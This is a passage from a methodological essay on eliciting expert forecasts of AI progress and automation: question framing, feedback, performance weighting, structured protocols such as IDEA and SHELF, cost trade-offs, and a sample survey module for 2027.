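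The pilot worked better as a test of its questions. Participants' written reasons showed that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. Some of the disagreement about energy use and disasters may therefore come from participants picturing different systems. A larger survey that collected only numbers would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have revealed this possible explanation.

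When a question asks about a policy such as restricting computing power, respondents may assume that governments adopted it because AI was advancing dangerously fast. Organisers can reduce this problem by saying in the question that governments adopted the policy for unrelated reasons.

### Reasons, feedback and track records

Explaining a forecast in writing takes time, and more effort doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) explained their answers and had incentives to be accurate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* suggests that they may have spent more time on their forecasts than people in many earlier exercises, but leaves open whether those forecasts were more accurate. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of discussion.

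The evidence for feedback is better, though it comes mostly from other fields. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health-technology forecasting, cites research suggesting that several rounds can improve accuracy. Briefings may also reduce overconfidence. In a pilot study of technology forecasting, people who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than people who had no help.

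Forecasters could also learn from the results of their earlier forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt on AI benchmarks, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Organisers could give more weight to experts with good track records. Suppose three experts put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 5%, 10% and 40%. With equal weights, the average is 18.3%, so the office in the example should prepare. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, it is 10.5%, so the office should wait. Reversing those weights gives 24.5%. Because the choice of weights can change the decision, it needs good evidence.

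Past accuracy is a better basis for weighting forecasters than confidence or reputation. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts of research results across 100 projects. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, but expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy. In the technology Delphi studies cited in *Past speculations of the future*, people who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge.

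The evidence for superforecasters' accuracy comes largely from questions with much shorter time horizons than HLMI. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the tournament asked mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. Until more AI forecasts can be checked, organisers should publish both the weighted and unweighted results.

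### Structured protocols

Cooke's method makes performance weights part of the survey. Experts give ranges for test quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. Those whose ranges are reliable and reasonably narrow get more weight on the survey's main questions. According to an article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, this could help because some experts who claim to be 90% sure of a range are right less than 10% of the time, while others are right about as often as they claim.

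For AI, the test questions could be about benchmark scores or revenue over the next six months. They would have to be hard enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones and varied enough that one surprising model release didn't decide everybody's score.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private estimates. They then discuss their reasons with a facilitator and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing those reasons. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) traces SHELF to microbial risk assessment and reports that GlaxoSmithKline and Novartis have used it or a similar method in drug development. The discussion can reveal that experts interpreted a question differently, but the group can also follow its most persuasive member.

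*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) for AI risks. Experts study the background material, then privately make estimates and write down their reasons. The organisers summarise the answers and focus the discussion on the largest disagreements, and each expert then revises their estimate separately. Experts give a low value, a high value and a best guess, then say how sure they are that the truth lies within their range. This should reduce the overconfidence that comes from asking for a range at a fixed level of confidence.

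These methods have long been used outside AI. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes structured elicitation as standard in high-stakes fields and cites work by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This shows that organisations find the methods useful, but not that the methods would make a forecast of HLMI accurate. Nuclear engineers can usually break a reactor into parts they understand, whereas AI researchers don't agree on what HLMI requires.

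The other obstacle is cost. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that elicitation is expensive and that few people understand both AI development and the areas where it could cause harm. They were interested in whether language models could replace some experts, but worried that the approach was new and lacked validation. *Scalable Delphi* cites one study in which models' scenario ratings correlated moderately with people's and were too positive. A panel of models might help organisers find confusing questions, but it can't show what AI researchers believe.

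### Trade-offs

Improving a survey's wording makes new results harder to compare with old ones. AI Impacts has kept ESPAI's results comparable by leaving its questions nearly unchanged, but this has also preserved the questions' problems. Organisers can improve the wording and keep most of the comparability by giving a random quarter of respondents the old version. With 1,700 people answering the timing questions, 425 would see the old wording, about as many as gave usable HLMI forecasts in 2022. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would also show how much of any change came from the revision. Organisers should repeat this comparison in later rounds, since the difference between the groups may not stay constant.

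With the same money and time, a survey can question many experts briefly or fewer experts at length. The 2,778 people who answered ESPAI in 2023 spent roughly 740 hours on it, at an estimated 16 minutes each. The same total would give about 247 people three hours each. The largest possible margin of error on an average probability would then be about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for ESPAI's HLMI question. This may be worthwhile if longer elicitation removes a framing effect of 10 points or more, but fewer people would agree to take part, which could worsen nonresponse bias.

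Evidence from energy forecasting suggests that whether experts answer in person affects their forecasts. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the costs of five energy technologies in 2030. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges than those who answered online or by mail, and were more optimistic about the best case. The wider ranges are probably an improvement, since experts are often overconfident. But the comparison is between different studies, so the format may not be the only cause, and the forecasts can't be checked against actual costs until 2030.

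A survey can get some of both benefits by asking everyone a short set of questions and then inviting a few respondents, chosen at random, to a longer session. The organisers can compare the forecasts these respondents give before and after the session. If the session consistently moves forecasts in one direction, the organisers can estimate how more thought might change the other respondents' forecasts.

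Questions about the broad event people care about are the hardest to resolve precisely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such long-range questions poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. They propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. LEAP's question about a future vote follows the same idea. To address the problems with that question, titotal suggests asking forecasters separately for their own belief. This adds only one question and is worth doing whenever the event is hard to resolve.

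### A survey module

The following module would suit the office in the example if organisers sent it out in early 2027. It specifies 90% of occupations because people may disagree about how literally to take "all".

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Event | "An occupation is automatable when machines could do all the work of a typical worker in it, including physical work and planning, at least as well and at no greater cost. Ignore whether employers use the machines." |
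| Check | "Machines could do everything a surgeon does, but no hospital uses them. Is surgery automatable under this definition?" |
| Fixed years | "How likely is it that at least 90% of today's occupations will be automatable by the end of 2031? By the end of 2036? By the end of 2046? Include the chance that it happens earlier." |
| Fixed probabilities | "By the end of which year is there a 10% chance that at least 90% of today's occupations will be automatable? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? You can answer 'never' to any of these." |
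| Reconciliation | "This graph shows your six answers. If they conflict, you can change any of them or leave them as they are." |
| Near-term test | "In late 2028, independent judges will compare AI systems with human experts on 20 month-long AI research projects. How likely is it that they rate the AI's work at least as highly on 10 or more?" |
| Link | "Suppose AI reaches that standard. How likely is it that at least 90% of today's occupations will be automatable by the end of 2036? How likely is it if AI falls short?" |
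| Policy | "Suppose a law passed for reasons unrelated to AI progress halves the growth of computing power for AI from 2028. What is your probability for 2036?" |
| Reasons | "What is the best argument for a lower probability than yours for 2036? What is the best argument for a higher one?" |

The organisers should randomise which answer form comes first. They would also have to arrange and pay for the 2028 test before sending the survey, because the question can't be resolved if the test never happens. The test is the most expensive part of the module, since twenty projects of a month each would require 20 months of human expert time.

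After the link question, the software should calculate each person's overall probability from the formula above and show it beside their earlier answer for 2036. This would let people who misunderstood the condition correct their answers. As with the graph, the organisers should keep both the original and the revised answers.

With 1,700 respondents, 425 would get ESPAI's old HLMI questions and 1,275 would get the new module. About 640 of the 1,275 would see each answer form first, so the margin of error on each group's average probability would be at most 3.9 percentage points. Sixty randomly chosen respondents could then go through the IDEA procedure in small groups, with their results reported separately.

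The organisers should publish the mean, median and middle half of the forecasts for the end of 2036. They should report these separately for answers to each question form from people who saw that form first, for the reconciled answers, and for the old wording. Getting these figures from the fixed-probabilities form would require fitting a curve to each person's answers, and the report should say so. Publishing anonymised individual answers would let others apply their own thresholds.

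The office should write down its 15% threshold before it sees any results. If the mean is above 15% in every version, the office can prepare without deciding which wording is best. If the mean is above 15% in some versions and below it in others, the office can use the answers to the link question to judge whether the 2028 test could settle the choice, and compare the value of waiting with the risk that the event comes first.
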